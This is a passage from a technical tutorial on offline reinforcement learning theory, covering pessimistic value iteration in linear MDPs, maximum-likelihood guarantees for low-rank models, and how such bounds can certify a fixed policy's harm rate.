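The theorem has an absolute constant c, but its value isn't stated. The proof requires 36 + 8 log(64c²) ≤ c²/4, which first holds at c ≈ 22.

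Jin and colleagues also show how to avoid the union bound over functions. They divide the trajectories into H groups and use a different group for the regression at each step. The function V̂_{h+1} is then independent of the noise at step h, so β needs to grow only like √d·H. But each regression has only K/H trajectories, which makes the roots about √H times larger. Splitting is worthwhile when H is small compared with d. With d = 3 and H = 20, it would make β about 1.7 times smaller and the roots about 4.5 times larger.

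### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), uses these error bars to choose a policy. It starts by setting V̂_{H+1} = 0, since no reward remains after the last step, and then does the following for h = H, H − 1, …, 1.

1. Regress r + V̂_{h+1}(s') on φ(s, a), using the K recorded transitions at step h. This gives a coefficient vector ŵ_h.
2. Subtract the penalty Γ_h(s, a) = β√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) from the prediction φ(s, a)·ŵ_h.
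3. Truncate the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can pay. Call it Q̂_h(s, a).
4. In each state, choose the action with the largest Q̂_h(s, a), and let V̂_h(s) be that largest value.
5. Step back to h − 1.

Algorithms that keep gathering data often add the same quantity to the estimate instead of subtracting it. Steier's explanation is that a high estimate for a poorly known action is useful if the learner can try the action and find out how good it is, but with a fixed dataset nothing will correct the mistake.

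The estimate V̂_h contains square roots, truncations and a maximum, so it isn't linear in the features. The regression at the previous step is still valid because, in a linear MDP, the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in φ. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that this is why a learner can subtract the penalty at each state-action pair in a linear MDP, whereas weaker linearity assumptions call for a different form of pessimism.

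When the features are one-hot, the algorithm reduces to counting with a penalty for small counts. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives this version, with a penalty proportional to H/√N for a state-action pair observed N times. A pair that was never observed gets the same penalty as a pair observed once.

### The guarantee for any valid penalty

Jin and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 doesn't assume linearity. It requires only that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty Γ_h(s, a) is at least as large as the regression error at every pair and every step. When that event occurs, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

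V^{π*} − V^{π̂} ≤ 2 Σ_h E_{π*}[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

where π* is the optimal policy and E_{π*} averages over its visits in the true system.

The proof tracks how far each estimate falls short of what it should be, given the estimate for the next step:

ι_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[V̂_{h+1}(s') | s, a] − Q̂_h(s, a).

If the error bars hold, ι_h lies between 0 and 2Γ_h. The prediction is off by at most Γ_h in either direction, so subtracting Γ_h leaves the estimate between 0 and 2Γ_h below the target. Raising a negative estimate to 0 cannot push it above the target, because rewards are never negative. Capping the estimate at H − h + 1 has no effect, because an estimate no higher than the target is already within that limit.

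The errors then add up along a policy's visits, as in the simulation lemma. Along π̂ the sum is exact:

V^{π̂} − V̂_1 = Σ_h E_{π̂}[ι_h].

For any other policy π there is an inequality, V^π − V̂_1 ≤ Σ_h E_π[ι_h], because π̂ always takes the action with the largest Q̂_h and π may not. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

V^π − V^{π̂} ≤ Σ_h E_π[ι_h] − Σ_h E_{π̂}[ι_h] ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π[Γ_h].

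The last inequality drops the sum over π̂'s visits, since ι_h is never negative. The argument works for every comparison policy π, so if the data cover the optimal policy badly but a second-best policy well, π̂ still does almost as well as the second-best policy or better.

### Spurious correlation

Without the penalty, the sum over π̂'s visits would be the main problem. The estimate at any fixed pair might be too high or too low, but π̂ is chosen because its estimates are high, so it tends to visit pairs where chance has inflated them. Jin and colleagues call this dependence between the policy and the errors "spurious correlation".

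Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward can fail even with a single state and a single step. Suppose one action has an average reward of 1 and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. Another 100 actions have an average reward of 0, with one trial each, and every reward has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The highest of those 100 single-trial rewards will be about 2.5 on average, so a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will almost certainly pick one whose average reward is 0.

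If we now subtract 4/√N from each estimate, where N is the number of trials, the good action scores about 0.96. A worthless action can beat it only if its single trial gives a reward above 4.96, and the chance that any of the 100 does so is below 1 in 20,000. The large penalties on the worthless actions keep them from winning by luck, so we don't need more data about them.

Jiang and Xie put the general argument in one line. Let R⁻(a) be a lower confidence bound on the reward R(a), and let â be the action with the highest R⁻. For any other action a,

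R(a) − R(â) ≤ R(a) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a) − R⁻(a).

The loss is at most the amount by which R⁻ underestimates the comparison action. The uncertainty about all the other actions drops out.

### The linear guarantee and its rates

Theorem 4.4 applies this to linear MDPs. With λ = 1 and the β given above, the error bars hold with probability at least 1 − ξ, and hence

V^{π*} − V^{π̂} ≤ 2β Σ_h E_{π*}[√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ)].

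Jin and colleagues call the result "assumption-free" with respect to coverage. The bound holds for any dataset from the system, but it is informative only if the roots are small along the optimal policy's path.

Corollary 4.5 adds a coverage condition to get an explicit rate. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − ξ/2, Λ_h is at least I + c†·K·Σ_{π*} in every direction and for every starting state, for some constant c† > 0. The quantity 1/c† plays the role of the optimal policy's relative condition number. The loss is then at most

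c'·d^{3/2}·H²·√(log(4dHK/ξ)/K), where c' = 2c/√c†.

β contributes a factor of dH, and summing over steps contributes another H. The average root is at most the square root of the trace of Σ_{π*}Λ_h⁻¹, and that trace is at most d/(c†K), which gives the remaining √d. If the optimal policy's features span only r dimensions at each step, √r replaces √d.

The powers of d and H matter in practice. With d = 3, H = 20, ξ = 0.05 and c' = 1, the bound falls below 1, on a scale from 0 to 20, only after about 120 million trajectories.

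Corollary 4.6 gives the same rate under a condition that doesn't involve the optimal policy. It assumes independent trajectories from one behaviour policy, K at least a constant times d·log(4dH/ξ), and a smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ρ of at least a constant divided by d. When feature vectors have length at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed 1/d, so the last assumption requires nearly even coverage of all directions. The three-mode dataset fails it because its smallest eigenvalue is zero, but Corollary 4.5 can still apply to that dataset if the optimal policy avoids mode 3.

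### How much any algorithm could improve on this

Theorem 4.7 shows that the sum of roots in the bound is unavoidable. For any algorithm, Jin and colleagues construct a linear MDP and a dataset for which

E[ (V^{π*} − V^{π̂}) / Σ_h E_{π*}[√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ)] ] ≥ c,

where c is a positive constant unrelated to the c in β.

In their construction, only the first decision matters. Each action leads to either a good state or a bad state, where the system then stays, and the good state gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. One of two candidate actions reaches the good state with probability p*, and all other actions do so with a lower probability p. If the data contain n trials of each candidate, no method can reliably tell which is better when p* − p is around 1/√n. Choosing wrongly then lowers the expected return by (p* − p)(H − 1), which is about H/√n. The sum of roots is also of order H/√n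 when the candidates make up a fixed share of the data.

The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by the factor β, which contains d, H and a logarithm. The lower bound applies to the worst system for each algorithm, so an algorithm may learn much faster in easier systems.

### From planning to certifying a fixed policy

A verifier usually has a policy π already and wants to bound its value. The algorithm needs only one change. In place of the maximum over actions, average over the actions that π takes:

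V̂_h(s) = Σ_a π(a | s)Q̂_h(s, a).

The errors again add up exactly, this time along the visits of π, and ι_h still lies between 0 and 2Γ_h. With probability at least 1 − ξ,

V^π − 2 Σ_h E_π[Γ_h] ≤ V̂_1 ≤ V^π.

So V̂_1 is a lower bound on the policy's true value. For an upper bound, add the penalty instead of subtracting it and truncate in the same way. The same argument gives

V^π ≤ V̂⁺_1 ≤ V^π + 2 Σ_h E_π[Γ_h].

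If each of the two bounds fails with probability at most ξ, both hold with probability at least 1 − 2ξ. For harm, a safety case needs the upper bound. The harm reward is linear in φ because it is a function of the next state. The total harm reward never exceeds 1, so the verifier can truncate at 1 and replace the factor H in β with 1.

V̂_1 and V̂⁺_1 can be computed from the data, φ, and π, without knowing the policy's visits in the true system. Those visits appear only in the statement about how tight the bounds are. If the data cover π poorly, the interval is wide but still valid, and the verifier can see its width.

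Truncation also helps when a policy only rarely leaves the data. Each visit to an uncovered pair adds at most 1 to the upper bound on harm, however large the untruncated penalty is, so the bound can be useful even if the policy's relative condition number is infinite.

The policy must be fixed before looking at the data. Searching the same dataset for a high-scoring policy would make V̂ depend on the noise through the choice of policy as well. For a finite set Π of candidates, a union bound over Π restores the guarantee, which is why Jiang and Xie's bounds for such searches contain a log|Π| term. PEVI's output doesn't need this correction, because the list of functions behind β already allows for the maximum over actions. Its V̂_1 is therefore a valid lower bound on the value of π̂.

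Because the policy's visits are unknown, errors at different state-action pairs cannot cancel as they can in the mean-feature form of coverage.

### The bars at u, v and w

For the three-mode dataset with λ = 1, Λ is diagonal with entries 901, 101 and 1, which are the numbers of transitions through each mode plus λ. For u, with features (0.5, 0.5, 0), the root is

√(0.25/901 + 0.25/101) ≈ 0.052.

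The table also lists an equivalent number of observations, 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) − 1. This is how many times a state-action pair with its own coordinate would have to occur to have the same √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The error bars use d = 3, H = 20, K = 1,000, ξ = 0.05 and c = 1, which make β about 230. The bars are on a scale from 0 to 20, the range of the total reward over 20 steps.

| Pair | Root | Equivalent observations | Error bar β × root | Root with unlimited data of the same mix |
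|---|---|---|---|---|
| mode-1 pairs | 0.033 | 900 | 7.7 | 0 |
| mode-2 pairs | 0.100 | 100 | 23 | 0 |
| u | 0.052 | 362 | 12 | 0 |
| v | 0.069 | 208 | 16 | 0.05 |
| w | 1 | 0 | 230 | 1 |

The roots rank the pairs sensibly. The pair u never occurs in the data, but the data are as informative about it as 362 direct observations would be. With enough data of the same kind, its root would approach zero. At v, the 5% weight on the missing mode keeps the root at 0.05 or above, so no amount of such data can be more informative about v than 399 direct observations. The data contain no information about w.

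The roots don't depend on the rewards or on which next states were recorded, so a verifier can map the gaps in a dataset before deciding what counts as harm. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses this to isolate an error term that doesn't depend on which transitions have reward labels. The paper then replaces the average root along an optimal policy's path with the largest root among recorded transitions, arguing that pessimism keeps the learned policy near the data. But pessimism doesn't constrain the optimal policy, which may leave the data. Here the largest recorded root is 0.10, but a policy that always uses w has a root of 1.

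The absolute size of the bars is much less useful than their ranking. At u, a bar of 12 on a scale of 20 barely constrains the value, and c = 1 is generous. The proof requires c ≈ 22, which would make the bar about 265. Even with c = 1, PEVI would learn nothing from these 1,000 trajectories. At the last step the reward is at most 1 and the smallest penalty is 7.7, so truncation sets every estimate to zero. The same happens at each earlier step, so the algorithm chooses among tied actions. Even for mode-1 pairs, the penalty falls below 1 only after about 76,000 trajectories.

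The harm probability at u is the average of the mode-1 and mode-2 probabilities. An ordinary calculation from 900 and 100 observations gives it a standard error of about one percentage point. The theoretical error bar for harm, with 1 in place of H, is 60 percentage points even with c = 1.

Part of the difference comes from using a bound that holds for every possible V̂. When the verifier considers only harm at the next step, V is a fixed function, so it can use the simpler noise bound. With δ = 0.05, this gives β ≈ 6.9 and an error bar of about 36 percentage points at u. Most of the remaining difference comes from treating each outcome as if its noise could fill the whole range from 0 to 1, when an event with probability 1% has a standard deviation of only about 0.1.

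The bar at v is also too wide. As the data grow, it approaches 0.05β, which is at least 11.5 on the 20-point scale. But the missing mode's coordinate of θ is an expected reward between 0 and 20, so with weight 0.05 it can change the prediction by at most 1. The bar is larger because β includes an allowance for noise, and the formula applies that allowance even in a direction with no observations and hence no noise. A verifier who knows the modes can get a much tighter bar by estimating the first two from data and adding the worst case for the third.

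### Sharper bounds

Several papers have reduced the powers of d and H. Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, observe that PEVI weights every transition equally in the regression, although some outcomes are much noisier than others. Their algorithm uses half the data to estimate the variance of V̂_{h+1}(s') at each state-action pair, with one regression for the average of V̂_{h+1} and another for the average of its square. It then weights each transition in the other half by 1/σ̂², where σ̂² is the larger of the estimated variance and 1.

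The main part of the resulting bound is

√d · Σ_h E_π[√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ)],

up to logarithms, where Λ_h now contains the weighted features. This improves on PEVI by a factor of √d. The explicit factor H from β also disappears, because the weights already contain the scale of the noise. With one-hot features the dependence on the horizon falls from H² to H^{3/2}. A further term of 2H⁴√d/K shrinks faster as the data grow. If the system is deterministic, Yin and colleagues find that the main part vanishes and the loss falls like 1/K.

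When all features are nonnegative, a modified penalty uses the square root evaluated at the average feature instead of the average of the square roots. Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound of nearly the same form, so the worst-case guarantee can't be improved much.

These results require the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ρ to be positive, which rules out the three-mode dataset. Yin and colleagues suggest restricting the algorithm to the directions that the data cover, but this leaves a loss that may never shrink to zero. The weighting, as defined, also has no effect for harm probabilities. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the minimum of 1 always applies and all the weights are equal. Yin and colleagues say that the minimum is there for technical reasons. Without it, rare harm would be a favourable case because its variance is small.

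The benefit is clearer when states and actions are few enough to count. There the best known bound is, up to logarithms and smaller terms,

Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d_h^{π*}(s, a) · √(Var_h(s, a) / (K·ρ_h(s, a))),

where Var_h(s, a) is the variance of the reward at step h plus the optimal value of the next state. Each pair contributes the share of visits that the optimal policy makes to it, multiplied by roughly the standard error of an average over its records. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this the intrinsic offline learning bound and notes that it includes the earlier optimal worst-case bounds as special cases.

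Jin and colleagues' method also extends to feature vectors with infinitely many dimensions, defined by a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The root is then, up to scaling, the standard deviation that a Gaussian process would assign to the prediction. The bound has a measure of the kernel's effective number of dimensions in place of d.

All of these losses shrink like 1/√K in general. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) shows that learning can be faster when the best action in each state is clearly better than the rest. Let Δ be the smallest positive gap between the values of an optimal action and another action in the same state. The paper's algorithm runs PEVI on increasingly large portions of the data, allowing only actions that the behaviour policy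 might take, and combines the resulting policies into an ensemble.

The loss is then at most of order

d³H⁵κ³/(Δ·K),

up to logarithms, where κ is the optimal policy's concentrability. This requires coverage of the optimal policy only, and the data may come from a learner that changed its behaviour over time. Without a gap, the algorithm's loss is of order d^{3/2}H²κ/√K. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues also identify a case in which the loss becomes exactly zero after a finite number of trajectories. The optimal actions must be unique, and their features in states that the optimal policy reaches must span their features in states that the behaviour policy reaches.

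These fast rates help more with choosing a policy than with certifying one. To find the better of two actions, a learner needs only enough data to tell their values apart. If one causes harm 1% of the time and the other 4%, a few thousand trials of each are ample. After that the choice is almost always right, but the estimate of the 1% harm rate still has a standard error proportional to 1/√K. Showing that this rate is below 1.1% would take far more data than choosing the action did.

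## What maximum likelihood guarantees when the features are learned

The error bars for linear MDPs rely on a known feature map φ. In a low-rank MDP, the learner has to find φ as well as μ, and the standard method is maximum likelihood. If the true model is among the candidates, this method limits the learned model's average error on the data, but it gives no error bar for an individual state-action pair.

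### The estimator and its guarantee

The learner starts with a class M of candidate models. Each candidate is a pair (μ, φ) for which μ(s')·φ(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states at every (s, a). Given n recorded transitions, maximum likelihood picks the candidate that maximises

(1/n) Σ_i log(μ(s'_i)·φ(s_i, a_i)).

The average log-likelihood of a candidate model is the average log probability of each observed next state under that model. The learned model is P̂(s' | s, a) = μ̂(s')·φ̂(s, a).

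Unlike ridge regression, maximum likelihood generally has no explicit solution here, because its objective contains a product of two unknowns. Agarwal and colleagues assume an oracle, a subroutine that always finds the best candidate. In practice, people train neural networks and hope to come close.

Suppose the class contains P*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[TV(P̂, P*)²] ≤ 2ζ, where ζ = log(|M|/δ)/n,

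and |M| is the number of candidates. The constant 2 applies to total variation on the scale from 0 to 1. Uehara and colleagues use the same name for the sum of absolute differences, which is twice as large, so the constant for their version would be 8.

For example, with 3 × 10⁴³ candidates and δ = 1%, log(|M|/δ) is about 105. A million transitions then give ζ ≈ 0.0001, and the root-mean-square error is at most about 1.4%. With a constant of 1 instead of 2, the bound would be about 1%.

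Doubling the number of candidates adds only 0.7 to the 105, so the class can be very large. But a neural network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 11 million. Even with a constant of 1, this calculation gives no information until n exceeds 11 million, and it requires about 110 billion transitions for an error of 1%.

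### Why the guarantee holds

When the transitions are independent draws, the proof is short. Compare a candidate P with the true model through the product

R(P) = Π_i √(P(s'_i | s_i, a_i) / P*(s'_i | s_i, a_i)).

The expected value of each factor is 1 − h/2, where

h = E_ρ[ Σ_{s'} (√P(s' | s, a) − √P*(s' | s, a))² ].

The sum inside the brackets is the squared Hellinger distance between the two next-state distributions. (Some papers define it with an extra factor of ½.) Since the draws are independent, the expected value of R(P) is (1 − h/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh/2).

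By Markov's inequality, R(P) exceeds its expected value by a factor of more than |M|/δ with probability at most δ/|M|. Adding up these probabilities over all candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

R(P) ≤ (|M|/δ)·e^(−nh/2).

The learned model P̂ has the highest likelihood of all the candidates, which include P*, so R(P̂) is at least 1. The learned model's h is therefore at most 2ζ. TV² is no larger than the squared Hellinger distance at every pair, so this bound on h gives the guarantee.

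Suppose the true probability of harm is 1% and a candidate assigns it 4%. Each transition multiplies the expected value of R by about 0.995. After about 20,500 transitions, that value has fallen to e^(−105), which is low enough to rule out the candidate in a class of this size.

The square root avoids a problem with logarithms. The expected log of P*/P is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if a candidate gives probability zero to something that can happen. Standard arguments about averages require bounded quantities, so they don't apply directly to the log-likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adapt existing statistical results on maximum likelihood. Their proof also covers data collected by choosing actions based on earlier results, in which case the average is over the distributions the recorded pairs came from.

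### Infinite classes

A class with continuous parameters has infinitely many members, so log|M| is infinite. Uehara and Sun replace |M| with a bracketing number. A bracket is a pair of functions l ≤ u, and it contains every model whose probabilities lie between them. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of brackets needed to contain the whole class when each bracket has u − l at most ε everywhere.

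The upper function u gives every transition at least as much probability as any model in the bracket, so if the data rule out u, they rule out the whole bracket. Grouping models that are close together would not achieve this, because a model can give a recorded transition probability zero even when a nearly identical model does not.

The probabilities in u can add up to slightly more than 1. When the number of states |S| is finite, Uehara and Sun choose ε = 1/(n|S|), which keeps the excess to at most 1/n. Over n transitions, this excess multiplies the relevant expected value by at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than e. The guarantee therefore changes only in that log N(ε) replaces log|M| and the constant is larger. For continuous states, the volume of the state space replaces |S|.

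One example is the class of models of the form θ·ψ(s, a, s'), where ψ is known and θ is an unknown d-dimensional vector of length at most R. The bracketing number is at most (cR/ε)^d for some constant c. Its logarithm is roughly d log n, so the guarantee depends on the number of parameters instead of the size of the class.

### If the true model is not in the class

The proof uses realizability only to show that P̂ fits the data at least as well as P*. If P̂'s average log-likelihood is instead lower than P*'s by g, the same steps give h ≤ 2ζ + g. This shortfall can arise because training stopped before reaching the best candidate, or because the class doesn't contain P*. In the second case, it generally doesn't shrink with more data. A verifier can't measure g because that requires the likelihood of P*.

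Steier lists misspecification as a poorly understood problem for learning from fixed datasets. Existing guarantees assume exact realizability. There is no sharp analysis, with practical algorithms, of how misspecification error combines with sampling error and poor coverage.

Even when transitions have low rank, the model class must be limited for a learned model to generalize beyond its data. Agarwal and colleagues construct systems with N starting states and two actions, where one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. The action that leads to the good state can differ arbitrarily between starting states. The transitions have rank 2, but data about one starting state give no information about the others.

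They prove that any algorithm given at most N/2 trajectories fails on some such system. With probability at least 1/8, its policy falls short of the best one by at least 1/8, on a scale from 0 to 1. The likelihood guarantee is consistent with this, because a class containing all these systems has 2^N members, which keeps ζ above 1 until n exceeds about 0.69N.

### Why there is no error bar for each pair

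The error bars for known features work because the error in an expected value is φ(s, a)·(θ̂ − θ), with the same θ̂ − θ at every pair. When φ is learned, the error is

φ̂(s, a)·θ̂ − φ*(s, a)·θ*,

where φ* is the true feature map. The two terms contain different features, so there is no common factor to take out. One could join φ̂ and φ* into a single vector with 2d entries, in which the error is linear, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as before. But the resulting error bar depends on φ*(s, a), which nobody knows.

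Using φ̂ in the old formula can be badly misleading. Suppose an unseen pair in the three-mode dataset always goes through the missing mode, so its true features are (0, 0, 1), but the learned map gives it (1, 0, 0). The formula gives a root of 0.033, the same as for pairs whose mode has 900 observations, even though the data contain nothing about what follows this pair.

Uehara and colleagues subtract a penalty of this form, computed with φ̂. They prove only that the penalised value is nearly pessimistic on average over the starting states, and they stress that the penalty doesn't bound the model's error at each state-action pair.

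### What the learned features mean

Even perfect knowledge of P* determines the features only up to an invertible linear change, since μ can be adjusted to match. A verifier therefore can't conclude from one coordinate of φ̂ alone that it represents, say, the mode that leads to harm.

Requiring each φ(s, a) to be a probability vector makes the coordinates easier to interpret but does not fix the order of the modes. At pairs outside the data, φ̂ may also differ from φ* by more than a change of basis, as in the example above. Agarwal and colleagues note that the learned features may be inaccurate even when the learned model is accurate.

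The features are still useful for prediction on the data. For any function f with values between 0 and 1, the learned model's expected value of f is linear in φ̂, and at each pair it differs from the true expected value by at most TV(P̂, P*). The prediction's root-mean-square error under ρ is therefore at most √(2ζ), whatever basis the learner finds.

### What an average can hide

Consider a region, meaning any set of state-action pairs, that contains a share w of the data. The squared error inside the region contributes w times its own average to the overall average. If the overall average is at most ζ, then

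root-mean-square error within the region ≤ √(ζ/w).

The table applies this to the example with a million transitions and log(|M|/δ) ≈ 105.

| Share of the data | Transitions in the region | Error limit with constant 1 | Error limit with the proved constant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 32% | 46% |
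| 0.01% | 100 | none | none |

In the last row the formula gives more than 100%, so the model could be completely wrong throughout the region without violating the guarantee.

Since ζ/w equals log(|M|/δ)/(nw), where nw is the expected number of transitions in the region, the limit depends only on the region's own data, and the other 999,900 transitions don't tighten it. With a constant of 1, a region needs more than 105 transitions before the guarantee limits its error at all.

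Large errors can occur in such regions. Suppose a region has 91 equally common pairs, and each leads to one of two states with equal probability. For each pair, a candidate model in the class can give the two states equal probability, always predict the first, or always predict the second. All the candidates are correct outside the region. The class therefore has 3⁹¹ candidates, or about 3 × 10⁴³, including the true model.

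With 100 transitions in the region, more than a third of the pairs will typically occur exactly once. At each of these pairs, a candidate model that predicts the recorded outcome with certainty gives it twice the probability that the true model does. Maximum likelihood therefore selects that candidate, and its prediction is wrong by 50 percentage points. The root-mean-square error across all million transitions is still below 1 percentage point.

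With some other classes, data from outside the region can make the model accurate inside it, provided every candidate model uses the same few unknown parameters in both places. Showing this requires an argument about the particular class, because the bound on average error depends only on the class's size.

### From FLAMBE to variance-dependent bounds

Agarwal and colleagues proved the likelihood bound for FLAMBE, an algorithm that gathers its own data. In each round, FLAMBE collects data, refits the model by maximum likelihood, and plans in the model to find policies that reach new directions in feature space. It mixes these policies with random actions to collect the next round of data. The final model has an average one-step error of at most ε under every policy, which no method can guarantee from an arbitrary fixed dataset.

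This takes a number of trajectories of order

|A|⁹d⁷H²²·log(|M|/δ)/ε¹⁰,

up to logarithms, where |A| is the number of actions. Halving ε requires about a thousand times as many trajectories, and doubling the horizon about four million times as many. If the features are probability vectors over d modes, a version of FLAMBE reduces this to |A|⁵d⁵H¹¹·log(|M|/δ)/ε³.

A year later, Uehara and colleagues gave an algorithm for the discounted setting that needs only about d⁴|A|²·log(|M|/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵) samples, so halving ε requires four times as many. Its goal is narrower, because it finds a near-optimal policy for one reward instead of a model that is accurate for every policy. The analysis uses the same likelihood bound, so the improvement comes from better exploration and analysis, not from a more accurate estimator.

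More recent work extracts more from the same estimator. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, fit a model by maximum likelihood to K recorded trajectories and then plan pessimistically. They assume that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1 and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Compared with a policy π, the loss of the policy they find is at most a constant times

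√(C·Var_π·log(|M|/δ)/K) + C·log(|M|/δ)/K.

Here C measures how well the data cover π, and Var_π is the variance of π's total reward. The horizon doesn't appear, even in a logarithm. If the true transitions are deterministic, only the second term remains, and the loss shrinks like 1/K instead of 1/√K.

The improvement comes from keeping the Hellinger distance instead of immediately converting it to total variation. Wang and colleagues use the triangular discrimination, D = Σ(p − q)²/(p + q), which is within constant factors of the squared Hellinger distance. The means of two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 differ by at most 4√(Var·D) + 5D, where Var is the variance of either distribution. When Var and D are both small, this bound is much tighter than one based on total variation alone.

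The first term is about one fifth as large for a policy that causes harm in 1% of runs as for one that causes harm in 50%.

The Hellinger bound also has a direct use for one-step harm. It gives

√(average true harm) ≤ √(average predicted harm) + √(2ζ),

where both averages are over ρ. If the model in the running example predicts 0.4% on average, the true figure is at most about 0.6%. The total variation bound would give only 1.8%. A verifier who wants just this one average can do better by counting harmful transitions. But a count doesn't limit the squared errors at individual pairs, which can't cancel one another.

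These results still assume realizability and adequate coverage. Without them, the smaller variance term doesn't help a verifier at pairs that the data miss.

### Testing on held-out data

A common check is to train the model on some of the transitions and compute its average log-likelihood on the rest. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the size of the model class or require the class to contain the true model.

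A held-out score alone, however, doesn't measure the model's error, because the best achievable score depends on how random the system is, which is unknown. A perfect model of a noisy system can score as poorly as a bad model of a predictable one. Comparing two models on the same transitions shows which fits better, but both may be wrong.

The held-out transitions also come from ρ, so the score gives each region the same weight as the training average. Suppose a region makes up 0.01% of the data, and the model puts the probability of harm there at 1% when it is 40%. This mistake lowers the expected score by about 1.2 per transition in the region, but by only 0.00012 overall. If individual log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100,000 held-out transitions has a standard error of about 0.003, more than 25 times the effect.

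A mistake is easier to notice if the model gives harm a probability of exactly zero, because a single harmful transition then makes the score minus infinity. The verifier can also score each region separately, if it fixes the regions before looking at the results. In this example, the region would have about ten held-out transitions, about four of them harmful, which is enough to show that a predicted rate of 1% is wrong. This doesn't work for a region that never occurs in the data, because it has no transitions to score.

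## From error on the data to error under another policy

To use the likelihood guarantee in the simulation lemma, we must convert an average over ρ into an average over d^π. Density ratios do this directly, but they can be very large when there are many states. In a low-rank system, we can instead look one transition back and compare features rather than states.

### The direct route

Let g(s, a) be the total variation distance between P̂ and P* at a state-action pair. The average of g is at most the square root of the average of g², so

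E_{d^π}[g] ≤ √(E_{d^π}[g²]) ≤ √(C_∞·E_ρ[g²]) ≤ √(2C_∞ζ).

Uehara and Sun use this argument for general model classes, with their coefficient C†_π in place of C_∞. They warn that in large systems the density ratio can quickly become so large that the guarantee is vacuous.

Suppose a state consists of 50 on/off sensor readings. In the data each reading is on half the time, independently of the others, and under the target policy it is on 75% of the time. The state with all 50 readings on is then about 640 million times as frequent under the policy as in the data (1.5⁵⁰). With log(|M|/δ) = 105, as in the earlier example, the bound on the average error reaches 1% only after about 1.3 quadrillion transitions. A bound that uses the second moment of the ratio, which is about 70,000, still requires about 150 billion.

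### One step back

Uehara and colleagues avoid the ratio between states by using what they call a one-step-back inequality. They assume that P*(s' | s, a) = φ*(s, a)·μ*(s') and that ρ is the behaviour policy's occupancy. g can be any function of (s, a) with values between 0 and B.

In the discounted setting, a policy reaches a pair either at the start of a run or by a transition from an earlier pair. With d_0 as the distribution of starting states,

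E_{d^π}[g] = (1 − γ)·E_{s ~ d_0, a ~ π}[g(s, a)] + γ·E_{d^π}[G],

where G(s̃, ã) is the expected value of g at the pair that follows (s̃, ã), if π chooses the next action.

The low-rank assumption now makes G linear in the true features:

G(s̃, ã) = φ*(s̃, ã)·v, where v = Σ_s μ*(s) Σ_a π(a | s)g(s, a).

The error g doesn't have to be linear in anything. G is linear because the transition that leads to s factors through φ*.

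Next, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with the data covariance Λ* = n·E_ρ[φ*φ*ᵀ] + λI:

G ≤ √(φ*ᵀΛ*⁻¹φ*)·√(vᵀΛ*v).

The first root measures how well the data cover the previous pair's features. The quantity under the second root is n·E_ρ[G²] + λ‖v‖², and the usual normalisation of μ* ensures ‖v‖ ≤ B√d.

It remains to bound E_ρ[G²] by the error on the data. G² is at most the expected value of g² at the next pair. In that expectation π chooses the next action, whereas in the data π_b does. Let ω be the largest ratio π(a | s)/π_b(a | s). Switching from π's actions to π_b's costs at most a factor of ω. The pairs are then ones that the behaviour policy itself reaches after a transition, and these make up a share γ of ρ. Hence

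E_ρ[G²] ≤ (ω/γ)·E_ρ[g²].

The starting states need only the switch of actions, because they make up the remaining share 1 − γ of the data. Putting the parts together gives

E_{d^π}[g] ≤ E_{d^π}[√(φ*ᵀΛ*⁻¹φ*)]·√(γnω·E_ρ[g²] + γ²λdB²) + √((1 − γ)ω·E_ρ[g²]).

The average root is at most √(C_π·d/n), where C_π is the relative condition number for the true features.

When C_π is finite, a shorter argument removes the factor of d. The vector v is the same at every pair, so we can put x = v into the definition of C_π. With a finite horizon, this gives

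E_{d_{h+1}^π}[g] ≤ √(C_π·ω·E_{ρ_{h+1}}[g²]),

where C_π refers to step h. If C_π = 3, ω = 10 and each step has a million transitions, an error of at most 1.4% on the data becomes at most 7.9% under the policy. The earlier ten-step certificate allowed 0.06 percentage points per step, which would take about 17.5 billion transitions per step.

The longer form is still useful when C_π is infinite. Suppose the policy always visits pair v from the three-mode example, which sends 5% of its transitions through the missing mode. If λ grows with n, but more slowly, the part of the bound from the two covered modes shrinks to zero, and the missing mode leaves 0.05·√3, or 8.7 percentage points, when B = 1. The true contribution of that mode is at most 5 points.

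### What the action ratio pays for

The factorisation restricts which states a policy can reach, but not how the model's error depends on the action taken there. The data must therefore also contain the policy's actions, and ω accounts for this requirement.

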